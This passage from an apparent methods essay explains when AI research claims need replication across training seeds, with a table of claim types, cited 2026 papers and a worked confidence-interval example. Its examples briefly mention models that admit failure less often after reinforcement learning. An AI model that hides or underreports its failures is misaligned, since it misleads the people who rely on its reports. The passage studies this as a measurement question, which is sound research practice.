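The fall from 0.35 to 0.25 is a change within one network, so, measurement error aside, it doesn't need to be confirmed on other seeds. The difference between 0.25 and 0.30 comes from two separate pretraining runs, so it is weak evidence that intervening from the start works less well. BERT's bias score varies by far more than 0.05 between pretraining seeds, and averages over 25 models for each approach suggested, though not conclusively, that intervening from the start works better.

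So the need for reruns depends on the claim:

| Claim | Are other training runs needed? |
|---|---|
| This ablation stops the behaviour in the released checkpoint, on requests like those tested | No |
| At least one model of this kind can show the behaviour | No |
| This model admitted failure less often after reinforcement learning than before it | No |
| This kind of reinforcement learning makes models admit failure less often | Yes |
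| Recipe A produces safer models than recipe B | Yes, for both recipes |
| The same training will fix the next version | Yes, unless someone tests the next version itself |

The third and fourth claims are easy to confuse. Admissions fell more steeply in one of the runs by Feng and colleagues than in any other, and anyone using the model from that run would want to know about the fall, whatever happened in the other runs. But a developer who changed the reward because of that fall would be reacting largely to chance, since admissions rose in half of the runs.

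People who study one model can still claim too much, in two ways that training more seeds wouldn't fix. A checklist in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) exempts a paper from questions about generality if the paper claims only that some model behaved in a certain way at a certain time. Saying that the model has a capacity, or will behave the same way in future, counts as a general claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation supports a claim about its average effect over a set of prompts, but doesn't automatically show what the model would have done on one of those prompts under an intervention that nobody tried.

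A single pair of large runs can still be informative if smaller models show how much the effect usually varies from pair to pair. In the invented refusal experiment, the measured effects in five small pairs had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Suppose the laboratory then trains one large pair and measures an effect of 20 points. If large pairs vary as much as small ones, the 95% interval for the average effect at that size is 20 ± 2.776 × 6.5, or about 2 to 38. The laboratory could conclude that the added examples generally increase refusals in large models, though not by how much. If the measured effect were 12, the interval would be about −6 to 30, and the laboratory couldn't tell whether the examples generally increase or decrease refusals.

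This calculation extrapolates the spread between runs, rather than the effect itself, from small models to large ones, and that extrapolation needs its own justification. Madaan and colleagues found that the spread of benchmark scores stayed roughly constant as their models improved during training, and they suggest that it may stay similar in models trained for longer. But both failed runs in PolyPythias were at its largest model size, so an estimate from small models could be too low.
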